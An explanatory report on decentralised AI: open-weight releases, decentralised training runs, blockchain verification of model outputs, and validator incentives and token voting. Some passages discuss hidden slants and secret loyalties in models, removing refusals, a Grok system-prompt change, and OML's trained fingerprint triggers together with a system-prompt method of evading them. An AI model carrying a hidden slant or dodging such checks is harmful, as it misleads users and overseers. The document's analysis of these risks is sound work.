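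A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a difficult hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Leaving out data probably works for longer than training the model to refuse, since users would have to teach the model what it lacks instead of just removing the refusals. But a model that still solves four-fifths of the test's problems remains useful to an attacker.

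### Whether retraining removes a slant

Publication also spreads whatever opinions the developer trained into the model. Companies that build on Qwen or Kimi start from models whose makers have to follow China's content rules, and those companies' customers may not know it. This matters more for a school's history tutor, which might have to discuss Tiananmen Square, than for a coding assistant, which seldom does.

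Retraining can remove at least some of the censorship. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. In Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 questions, the new version no longer avoided these topics. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller model from the same project in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. The model answered freely at full precision, but a compressed version again refused some questions in line with the Chinese government's position. Retraining had apparently suppressed part of the behaviour without erasing it. Since most people can run a large model only in compressed form, anyone who retrains one should test the compressed copy too.

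Both of these tests looked mainly for refusals and official talking points on known topics. A mild slant on subjects nobody thought to test would be harder to find and therefore harder to train away. A secret loyalty would be harder still. The freedom to retrain also lets anyone add a slant to Kimi and publish the result under a new name.

### Alternatives that accept a smaller scale

Some advocates of decentralisation think much of it is possible without catching up with the frontier. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), maps nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, and draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study them. Vance-Law and Bligen found working alternatives at every layer of AI except chip manufacturing and training at frontier scale, which they concede remain concentrated.

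They also argue that the alternatives don't need to match the frontier. That is convincing for customer support or translation, where last year's model may be good enough. It is less convincing for security, because a bank using an older model for defence may face an attacker with a newer one. A catalogue of working systems also doesn't show how many people use them.

Konwinski wants to get closer to the frontier through a research commons, a shared institution that would give scientists from many universities and companies large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could then do advanced work without joining one of a few private laboratories, and more of them could look for mistakes in the technology. Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not propose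 openness regardless of risk, so someone at a commons would still have to decide which weights to publish.

Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. The hope is that scarcity would push its researchers towards better methods that the companies have overlooked. If they found and published such methods, the companies could use them too, with far more computing power. Unlike open weights alone, a commons could still give outsiders a say in the training data and the model specification. But its funders would strongly influence those choices, and if it trained its models in a single data centre, the centre's operator could stop the work.

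## Can a large model be trained without a central owner?

Decentralised training trains one model on computers that belong to many parties and communicate over the internet, so it does not rely on any single data centre. In March 2026, the company Covenant AI published a 72-billion-parameter model that at least 70 participants had helped train this way. The participants supplied the machines, but Covenant AI designed the model, chose its data and directed the training run. The run used about a thousandth of the computing that went into a frontier model.

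### Why slow connections get in the way

When many machines train one model, each usually holds a copy of it, processes its own batch of text and calculates how to adjust every weight. The machines then average their adjustments and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical, before starting the next batch. This exchange is quick inside a data centre, where the network moves tens of gigabytes a second between machines. A typical home connection uploads about 7.5 megabytes a second, which is more than a thousand times slower.

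Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over the internet. At 32 bits per weight, sending one set of adjustments and receiving the average would take about eight days. Training involved about 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines are another difficulty, even in a data centre. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. In an ordinary run, losing one machine stops all the others until the job restarts from a saved copy. Volunteers' machines can drop out every few minutes, so a decentralised run has to carry on without them. It also needs a way to reject faulty or malicious work from strangers.

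### Sending less

Machines that train a model together can exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. The machines average these changes and continue from the same new model. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them gives a slightly worse model.

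The DiLoCo researchers found only a small loss of performance at 500 local steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a steeper trade-off when it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model over slow connections. On the slower connection, going from 100 local steps to 1,000 raised the share of time the machines spent computing from 36% to 85%, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Adding machines also worsens results. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight does as much harm as cutting the training computation by a third. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

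The machines can also compress what they send, by rounding each number from 32 bits to as few as two and by sending only the largest changes. Each machine stores what it left out and adds it to its next update, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent. With *SPICE* (2026), a method of this kind, training hardly slowed when the link speed fell from 10 gigabits a second to one. Even the slower link was far faster than a typical home upload connection.

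Neither approach helps somebody whose computer is too small for the model, because DiLoCo and its relatives require every participant to hold a full copy, as *FoMoE* (2026) points out. The remedy is to split the model across machines. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, so one machine can hold a few layers and send its results to a machine that holds the next few. The machines have to send results for every piece of text, but the method suits large models better than small ones, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic and quadruples the calculation. The machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

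Part of post-training is easier to spread across machines, because each machine can generate practice answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that later tests suggested INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, but they could not tell whether the decentralised method was to blame.

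### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI combined local steps with heavy compression. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network with which Covenant AI has since broken, to coordinate participants and reward them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that repeated throughout the run:

1. Each participant trained its copy of the model for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, on text assigned to it.
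2. It divided the resulting changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded them to two bits.
3. It uploaded this update to online storage run by the company Cloudflare.
4. A validator chose up to 20 updates.
5. Every participant downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and applied the result, so that all had the same model again.

Each number kept in step 2 takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. An update for the whole model shrinks from about 290 gigabytes to about 2.

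The machines took 70 seconds to exchange updates in each round, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. Training for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with a seventh as many parameters, had to pause for more than eight minutes after every 38 minutes of work. Downloading twenty 2-gigabyte updates in 70 seconds takes about 4.6 gigabits a second, so an ordinary home connection would probably have been too slow. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second, which doesn't fit their own timing unless they meant megabytes.

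### How Gauntlet scores contributions

The validator scored updates using a procedure called Gauntlet. It measured the model's prediction error on a small sample of text, applied one participant's update and measured the error again. The more the error fell, the higher the update scored. In an invented example, an update that lowered the error from 2.400 to 2.397 would score higher than one that lowered it to 2.399.

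Testing every update this way would take too long, so the validator tested some participants each round and kept a running ranking, much like chess ratings. It also ran quicker checks on every participant, such as whether their copy of the model was up to date.

A participant could try to collect rewards by copying someone else's update. To catch this, the validator compared how much an update improved the model on the participant's assigned text and on other text. An honest update should improve the model most on the assigned text, so an update that improved it more on the other text got a negative score. Gauntlet also rescaled the updates so that one very large update could not dominate the average.

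On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The score measures only how well the model predicts text, so the validator could not use it to detect whether an update had also made the model more likely to argue against wealth taxes.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and LLM360's K2 from 2024. The first four rows of the table give scores for the models before post-training, and the last four give scores for the chat versions. All figures are percentages.

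| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
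| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the other two, although LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much text. It also performs far better than earlier decentralised models. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants its organisers had approved, scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing.

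But the data-centre models were two to three years old when Covenant AI published its results, and the field had advanced considerably since their release. The scores show that a group of strangers can train a model that matches an older data-centre model of the same size, but they are not evidence that such a group could match a current one.

The choice of data also affected the scores. Covenant AI ended the main training with a short phase, little more than 1% of the total, on higher-quality text that included many worked instructions. Before that phase, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU, below both its rivals.

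### What Covenant AI still decided

Participants chose whether to take part, but had no formal say in what they were building. Covenant AI set the model's design and selected the 1.1 trillion text fragments, most of them from a public collection of web pages. During the run, it lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants turned up than it had planned for, and made the model change less after each round when progress stalled near the end.

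The validator decided whose work counted. All the updates passed through Cloudflare's storage, so an outage or a cancelled account there could have interrupted the run. Covenant AI then did the post-training without the network.

Hardware limited participation as well. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips that together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the run was open mainly to companies and well-funded enthusiasts. Control spread much further after training, because Covenant AI published the weights under a permissive licence.

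### A run on gaming hardware

The company Pluralis Research tried to include people with much smaller machines. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026 it trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion text fragments. Contributors needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the kind found in expensive gaming computers, plus 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit internet connection. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributing machines, with about 60 connected at a time.

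Pluralis divided the model's layers into seven stages, and each machine held one stage. At 200 megabits a second, sending the results for one passage of text to the next stage would normally take more than three seconds. Pluralis designed the layers so that their results fitted into about a hundredth of the space. Machines holding the same stage also had to keep their copies similar. They did this by averaging 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued, so they averaged each weight once every 400 steps.

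For the same nominal computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s. Its prediction error stayed close to that of a data-centre run that Pluralis used for comparison. That run used the same compression and covered less than half as many steps, so the comparison mainly shows that unreliable machines did little harm. It does not show how much the compression affected the error.

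Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis ran every machine in the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the pooled computing power, and four more in each middle stage. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages. A Pluralis server controlled who could join. Applications came from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of these were never admitted, mostly because the run was full.

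No contributor had the whole model, and Pluralis wants to keep it that way. If nobody can obtain a full copy, the contributors could own the model together and share what it earns. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops methods for preventing such copying. The resulting model would be decentralised in a different way from one with open weights, because nobody could run it alone. In the 2026 run, though, Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and could presumably have assembled the whole model.

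### How far behind the frontier these runs are

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each text fragment, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion fragments, so its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, or about a thousand times as many. The Grok 4 figure is very uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

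| Training run | Parameters | Text fragments | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 1/16,000 |

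Covenant AI's claim to the largest decentralised run has a rival. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with the telephone company China Mobile, and that it was now retraining the model in public. The parameter count alone does not show which run was bigger, because the amount of computation also depends on the amount of training text.

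In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training was growing fivefold a year, a rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimated five and a half years, which would mean the middle of 2031.

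Whether the growth can last depends on how many machines people will contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest precedent. A training network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the Grok 4 estimate. Bitcoin suggests a higher figure because it pays its participants. Its mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of that value could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than Grok 4 needed. Epoch AI concluded from these two cases that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger but would not catch up with the frontier this decade. Even at equal scale, they would produce worse models because compression and infrequent exchanges reduce quality.

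The runs of 2026 give no reason to expect decentralised training to approach the frontier faster. Covenant-72B took less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B took a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Two runs are too few to show that the growth has ended, and Pluralis was testing small machines rather than trying for a record. Meanwhile, the largest data centres have grown. Epoch AI put them at about 300,000 H100 equivalents each in December 2025, and put the single largest at 1.5 million in November 2026. Covenant AI's run had twenty places per round with eight B200s each, a total of fewer than 400 H100 equivalents.

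Investors in these networks are more optimistic. In Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund backs several such companies, argues that the objections about feasibility, cost and scale have been overcome one after another. He expects networks that pay their contributors to win in the long run, because a company that gives away an expensive model has to absorb the loss. Payment might well attract more machines than goodwill does. But the article says that Pluralis used thousands of graphics chips, while Pluralis itself reports 330 contributing machines. Two successful runs at a thousandth of frontier scale or less also don't answer the objection about scale.

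Large companies can also adopt any method that the networks invent. Kryś and colleagues expect them to keep their lead for this reason, and because they can afford the best chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant of DiLoCo that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Control remains just as centralised when one company coordinates all the sites. Such methods might strengthen the largest developers by letting them combine sites when no single place can supply enough electricity.

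Decentralised networks may have a better chance where they can offer something that is hard to buy. Kryś and colleagues suggest private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, which owners might let a model learn from if the data never left their own machines. A network of hospitals could train a medical model this way, and it could be useful even if it were far from the frontier. If this kind of training grows, rules that rely on large, visible data centres will cover less of AI development.

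## How would blockchain validators and incentives govern an AI model?

Some blockchain projects want a network of paid participants to take over decisions that a company such as Covenant AI or OpenAI now makes alone about its model. Their proposals give the network up to three jobs: checking that the promised model produced an answer, scoring how good the answer was, and voting on rules such as the model specification.

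Suppose such a network runs a chatbot, and somebody asks it whether a wealth tax would work. Blockchains are best suited to checking whether the promised weights produced the reply, because that is a matter of calculation. Deciding whether the reply was fair requires judgement, and what "fair" should mean is partly a political choice.

### Checking that the promised model answered

An operator paid to run a large model could save money by running a smaller one, or could swap in a biased version. Users see only the text and might not notice. To make a swap detectable, the operator first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from all the weights. Changing a single weight would change the code. A checker then has to verify that the committed weights produce the operator's answer when given the user's question.

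The blockchain can't easily run the model, because all its computers repeat every calculation. On a network of 1,000 computers, each answer would take about 1,000 times as much computation as on a single computer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that run the model elsewhere and use the blockchain to record commitments, hold deposits and pay or fine people. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, carries out these tasks automatically.

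The simplest check is to have a second operator run the same model on the same text. Repeating every answer doubles the computation, but repeating a random one in twenty adds only 5% and still gives a 99% chance of catching an operator who cheats on 100 answers.

However, two machines that run the same model correctly can produce different answers, because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 gives 1,000, while adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Chips differ in the order they use, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the answers diverge.

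The Gensyn network uses software that gives identical results on all the hardware it supports. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, which is the project's own description, each decision comes with a receipt that lets anyone repeat the run. A research system called TAO instead accepts small differences between runs, within limits based partly on measurements of how much results normally vary between chips. With either method, whoever repeats the run needs the model's weights and the user's question, which rules out most closed models and many private conversations.

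An approach that takes less computation is to accept each answer unless somebody objects within a set time. The operator and the challenger both put down deposits. To settle a dispute, the smart contract compares their records of the calculation at the halfway point. If the records match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part in this way until one operation is left. A 500-fragment answer from a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, so this would take about 46 halvings. The contract then performs the remaining operation itself and fines whoever got it wrong.

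Arbitrum and Optimism, two services that process blockchain transactions, already settle disputes this way. Allen and colleagues explain that the method has not carried over to AI models because keeping verifiable records of so many steps takes too many resources. TAO and similar systems therefore compare larger operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. In either case, a false answer stands if nobody checks it in time. The waiting period is also inconvenient for a chatbot, though it may not matter for a decision about an insurance payment.

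An operator can avoid the wait by attaching a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced the answer. Anyone can verify the proof quickly, and it can hide both the weights and the question, so even a developer of a closed model could use this method. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, and the amount rises with the size of the model and the length of the text. The operator usually also has to simplify the model's numbers, which can change the answer slightly. Allen and colleagues regard proofs for language models as early-stage technology and say proving times would have to fall by orders of magnitude for real-time use. The lending project Qiro already uses such proofs for credit-risk models, which typically need far less computing than a chatbot.

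Secure hardware is much faster. A sealed-off part of a chip runs the model and signs the result with a secret key, so others can confirm which program ran. But users have to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the hardware could expose the key. This brings back some dependence on the chip industry, where control is already highly concentrated.

| Method | Extra cost | What users still have to trust | Main limit |
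|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the computation | A full run for every answer checked | The checkers do not collude with the operator | Honest machines can disagree |
| Disputes on challenge | Record-keeping, plus the cost of watching for errors | At least one honest person checks in time | Answers are not final at once |
| Cryptographic proof | Very high for large models | The mathematics and the software | Too slow for live conversation |
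| Secure hardware | Low to moderate | The maker of the hardware | Needs suitable chips |

Allen and colleagues leave open which of the four dispute methods adds the least overhead to an ordinary run. They give no single figure for any method, and the answer would depend on the model and how often people check it.

A successful check also proves less than users might assume. In May 2025, somebody at xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to bring up "white genocide". A check of the weights alone would have found nothing wrong. To detect the change, a check would have had to cover all the text the model received, and users would have needed to see that text or a commitment to an approved version of it. A network can prove that a model fetched a page from a particular website, but not that the page is accurate. If the developer trained the model to argue against wealth taxes, its answers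 would pass all these checks.

### What a stake can deter

A stake deters cheating only if the expected loss is large enough. On average, cheating pays if

gain > chance of detection × stake lost.

A validator who would lose a $1 million stake if caught cheating, and has a 20% chance of being caught, expects to lose $200,000 by cheating, so any bribe above that amount is enough to make cheating profitable. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would raise the minimum bribe to $800,000. Quadrupling the stake would have the same effect, but fewer people could afford to become validators.

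The formula assumes that slashing takes the whole stake. If the network takes only a tenth, a bribe of just over $20,000 is enough. Many validators also stake tokens that other people have entrusted to them. A validator who owns $100,000 of a $1 million stake has an expected personal loss of only $20,000 even if slashing takes everything, though getting caught could also cost them future fees.

Honest validators can lose their stakes by mistake. A validator with a 1% chance each year of wrongly losing $1 million would need an extra $10,000 a year in fees to cover the expected loss. If the network punished disputed judgements as well as provable errors, the risk would be higher and fewer people would want to be validators.

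Bias is especially hard to deter. If nobody can prove that an answer is biased, the chance of detection is close to zero and a stake of any size deters very little. Even a modest chance of detection would be a stronger deterrent, because shifting public opinion on a wealth tax, for example, would take thousands of biased answers. If each carried a separate 20% chance of detection, a validator who approved five of them would have a 67% chance of getting caught.

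### Publishing weights while keeping some control

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes that model owners use deposits so they can publish weights and still earn money from them. OML stands for "open, monetizable, and loyal". Open means that people can download the model and run it themselves, and monetizable means that its owners get paid for its use. Loyal means that the owners can restrict it to uses they consider safe and ethical. Unlike with a secret loyalty, users would know about this restriction.

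A first version, OML 1.0, enforces payment like this:

1. The owners train the model to give a secret response to each of many secret prompts. Every company that hosts the model gets a copy with its own set of these "fingerprints".
2. The host puts down a deposit and agrees to report and pay for each query from its customers.
3. Inspectors pose as customers and send the host's service some of the secret prompts.
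4. If the service gives the secret response and the host did not report the query, the host loses some or all of its deposit.

The team trained 1,024 fingerprints into Mistral 7B, a small open model, in about an hour on four data-centre chips. A host could try to hide the fingerprints with a system prompt. When the researchers used one to make the model answer in the style of Shakespeare, only 8.5% of the fingerprints worked. Training the model with varied system prompts raised that share to 98.4%.

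The inspectors can find only public services. Someone who runs the model at home can use it without paying, remove its refusals or give it a new political slant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 does not deliver loyalty. A fine can compensate for an unpaid fee, but it comes too late if someone has already used the model to plan an attack.

Stronger versions would make the model work properly only after a permission server approved the query. This would require secure hardware or a technique such as calculating with encrypted numbers, which the paper considers too slow for large models. The owners would decide who runs the permission servers and could choose to use only one. They could then cut off an individual user, which nobody can do to someone who has ordinary open weights.

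In the full design, everyone who improves a model receives a share of it. The owners decide how to develop the model and how far to restrict its use. That could spread control among many contributors, but a user who dislikes the model's answers about wealth taxes has no say unless they own part of it.

### How Bittensor turns scores into payments

Bittensor, the blockchain network that Covenant AI used for its training run, pays people for scoring the quality of AI work. It consists of many "subnets", each a market for one kind of work. People called miners do the work, and validators score it. According to Bittensor, the owner of each subnet designs the task and the scoring method. On a subnet for chatbot answers, the owner could therefore define what validators should count as a balanced answer.

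By default, each subnet distributes new tokens every 72 minutes. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, 18% go to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who back them with stake. The owner can change the split, but miners must get at least 33% and validators can get at most 50%. The validators with the most stake, up to 128 of them, may give scores.

A formula called Yuma Consensus turns the scores into payments. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake met or exceeded. It cuts higher scores down to this level, then averages all the scores, weighted by stake.

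In a simplified example, four validators rate how balanced a miner's answers about wealth taxes are. The answers argue against these taxes, and validator A, who agrees with them, rates them 0.9.

| Validator | Score given | Stake, case 1 | Score counted | Stake, case 2 | Score counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 40% | 0.5 | 55% | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 30% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 | 15% | 0.5 |
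| D | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Weighted score | | | **0.49** | | **0.71** |

In case 1, 40% of the stake supports a score of 0.9 and 90% supports 0.5, so the consensus is 0.5 and the formula cuts A's score to that. The weighted score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49. Without the cut, it would have been 0.65. In case 2, A holds more than half of the stake, so its score of 0.9 becomes the consensus and the miner's score rises to 0.71. A alone can decide what counts as balanced, even though the other three validators disagree.

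The formula limits generous scores but does not raise harsh ones. If A gave the miner 0 in case 1, the consensus would stay at 0.5, because B and C together hold half the stake. But the zero would still count in full, so the miner's score would fall to 0.29. A large minority could use this to reduce the income of miners whose answers it disliked.

On the real Bittensor network, each validator divides a fixed total of points among all the miners, so points withheld from one miner go to others. In Bittensor's example with three validators and three miners, a validator with 40% of the stake gives 60% of its points to one miner. The formula cuts that to 20%, which reduces the miner's share of the miners' pay from 33.5% to 26.1%.

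Validators earn more when the miners they supported do well. According to Bittensor's *bonds penalty*, the part of a validator's score for a miner that exceeds the consensus earns the validator nothing by default. Bittensor sometimes calls this slashing, but the validator keeps its staked tokens and loses only earnings and influence over rewards. The bribe formula still applies if lost earnings replace the lost stake.

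### Paying for agreement

Validator A lost income in case 1 because the other validators disagreed, without anyone having to show that A was wrong. A would also have lost income if it had been the only validator to read the answers carefully. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a guide for participants, says the system rewards evaluations that "predict the eventual convergence of other validators' evaluations". Predicting those evaluations amounts to finding the truth only if the other validators are looking for the truth and can recognise it.

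Suppose a network pays a validator $100 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The validator thinks an answer about wealth taxes is biased, but is 90% confident that the majority will approve it. The validator would earn an average of $90 by approving it and $10 by objecting. If every validator reasons like this, the network can approve an answer that most of them privately consider biased.

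A validator can also easily fake agreement by copying other validators' scores instead of examining the work. Bittensor tries to prevent this with commit-reveal, in which validators keep their scores hidden at first and reveal them later. This stops them from copying fresh scores, but old scores may still be good enough to copy when the best miners rarely change.

Bittensor defends the formula mainly by arguing that it resists manipulation as long as honest validators hold most of the stake. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a technical page with the same title as the guide, tests this by simulating networks with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. A dishonest group gives its own miners high scores to collect more tokens and, with them, more stake. The page uses "honest" and "majority" interchangeably and assumes that honest validators give objectively correct scores, which may not exist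 for political balance.

The protection was weaker when scores varied more. The honest group had to supply 60% of the useful work to keep 60% of the stake if validators on the same side scored alike, but 73% in the simulation with the most variation. With that much variation, a dishonest group with 40% of the stake and 30% of the useful work could gradually gain a majority. Scores for political fairness would probably vary a lot, so manipulation would be harder to distinguish from sincere disagreement.

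Bittensor is also designed to reward independent judgement. The formula averages a validator's support for a miner over many rounds, with each new round usually counting for 10% of the total. Validators who recognise a good miner early therefore earn more once others agree, which gives them a reason to look for good work that nobody else has noticed. But a validator who discovers a bias that the majority never acknowledges doesn't earn this early reward.

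Another answer is to score something measurable, as Covenant AI's Gauntlet did with prediction error. For political bias, a network could agree on a public test, such as asking the model for speeches on both sides of a hundred issues and counting refusals. Validators could repeat the test to check the result. ZkAudit, one of the research systems that Allen and colleagues describe, could in principle let a developer prove the result without publishing the model's weights or training data. But people would still have to choose the test, and a developer could train the model to pass it without removing its other biases.

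Gensyn replaces the human judges with an AI model. Its receipts would make it harder to change a verdict through bribery, because anyone could repeat the run. They show only that the model reached the verdict as specified. If the model were biased against wealth taxes, every computer would reproduce the biased verdict, so the choice of model and instructions would matter most.

### Voting on the model's rules

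Someone has to set the rules that validators apply. Bittensor's *kappa* explains that subnet owners can't change the half-of-stake threshold themselves. Its *Governance* says that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control such changes to the whole network. Allen and colleagues list Bittensor among projects that use token voting, but Bittensor's own documentation says it currently has no voting on the blockchain.

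Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (August 2026) describes a system, not yet in use at the time, that would add a vote on proposals. Two of three key holders would first have to approve a proposal within seven days. Up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners could then cancel it with 51% of the vote. Otherwise it would take effect automatically after one or two days. These votes would concern the network's software, not any AI model's output on politics.

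Many other blockchain projects let anyone who owns their tokens vote, usually with one vote per token. If a model specification were governed this way, users could buy a say in how the model should treat questions about a wealth tax. Wealthy people could buy a much larger say, and they have an obvious interest in the result. Low turnout makes control cheaper. If owners of only 10% of the tokens vote, just over 5% of all tokens is enough to win. Public voting also makes it easier to buy votes, because buyers can check how sellers voted.

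Some projects reduce the power of large holders with quadratic voting, in which each account's votes equal the square root of its number of tokens. Somebody with 10,000 tokens in one account would get 100 votes, while 100 people with 100 tokens each would together get 1,000. But the wealthy holder could also get 1,000 votes by dividing the tokens among 100 accounts. Preventing this requires identifying which accounts belong to the same person, which many blockchain users would regard as a loss of privacy.

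Token owners can also delegate their votes to representatives who have more time to study proposals. This can raise participation, but it gives popular representatives a lot of power. The distribution of tokens is another problem. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) found that a tiny share of accounts held most of the stake in nearly all of Bittensor's subnets.

Paying representatives might encourage them to study each proposal, but it can also distort their votes. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models representatives who care only about their pay and the effort of informing themselves. In this model, if one outcome seems more likely from the start, no payment rule can make honest voting strictly the best choice at every level of effort. Sharing the money in proportion to voting power makes representatives indifferent between voting honestly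 and dishonestly.

Beccuti and Schneider propose paying only representatives who vote with the winning side, and only if that side is large enough. When all representatives make the same effort, this rule can make honest voting the best choice, and under some conditions it leads to more effort and better decisions. But dishonest voting can also persist under the same rule. The model also assumes that a proposal has a correct answer, which is more plausible for a software repair than for the tone an AI should take on a wealth tax.

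A smart contract can automatically make a payment that token holders have voted for, but even after a fair vote for a new model specification, somebody still has to retrain the model. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could lose part of their stake if they failed to prove that training followed the decision. Methods for producing such proofs are not nearly advanced enough for large models. They might eventually show that a developer used the agreed data and training procedure, but not that the model's answers are fair.

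Allen and colleagues consider votes more suitable for some decisions than for others. Most token holders lack the expertise to choose how many layers a model should have, and they could not vote on each of the trillions of text fragments used in the first stage of training. They could more sensibly vote on values, data for post-training, or some of the standards a model should meet before release. Existing projects have mostly limited votes to technical settings of their networks.

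Different communities could also use open weights to govern their own versions of a model, without agreeing on one meaning of "neutral". One might tell its version to give equal space to both sides of the wealth-tax debate, and another to follow the economic evidence. Each community would need rules about who may join, because otherwise opponents could buy tokens or create many accounts and outvote the people who use the model.

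## Do blockchain-based AI networks spread control in practice?

Bittensor's formula for combining validators' scores stops restraining a group of validators once the group holds half of the stake. Lui and Sun measured how many wallets (accounts that hold tokens) it would take to form such a group. They collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and less than half in only three subnets.

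### How few wallets make a majority

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. The largest subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in the data, but a subnet has room for only 256 participants at once, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026), so many of the counted wallets had probably left. In Lui and Sun's snapshots of single days, it typically took 1% to 2% of wallets to reach a majority, which is three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256.

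Most wallets belonged to miners, and the formula doesn't count a miner's own stake. Stake was less concentrated among validators alone, but the top 1% still held about 66% of it in the median subnet.

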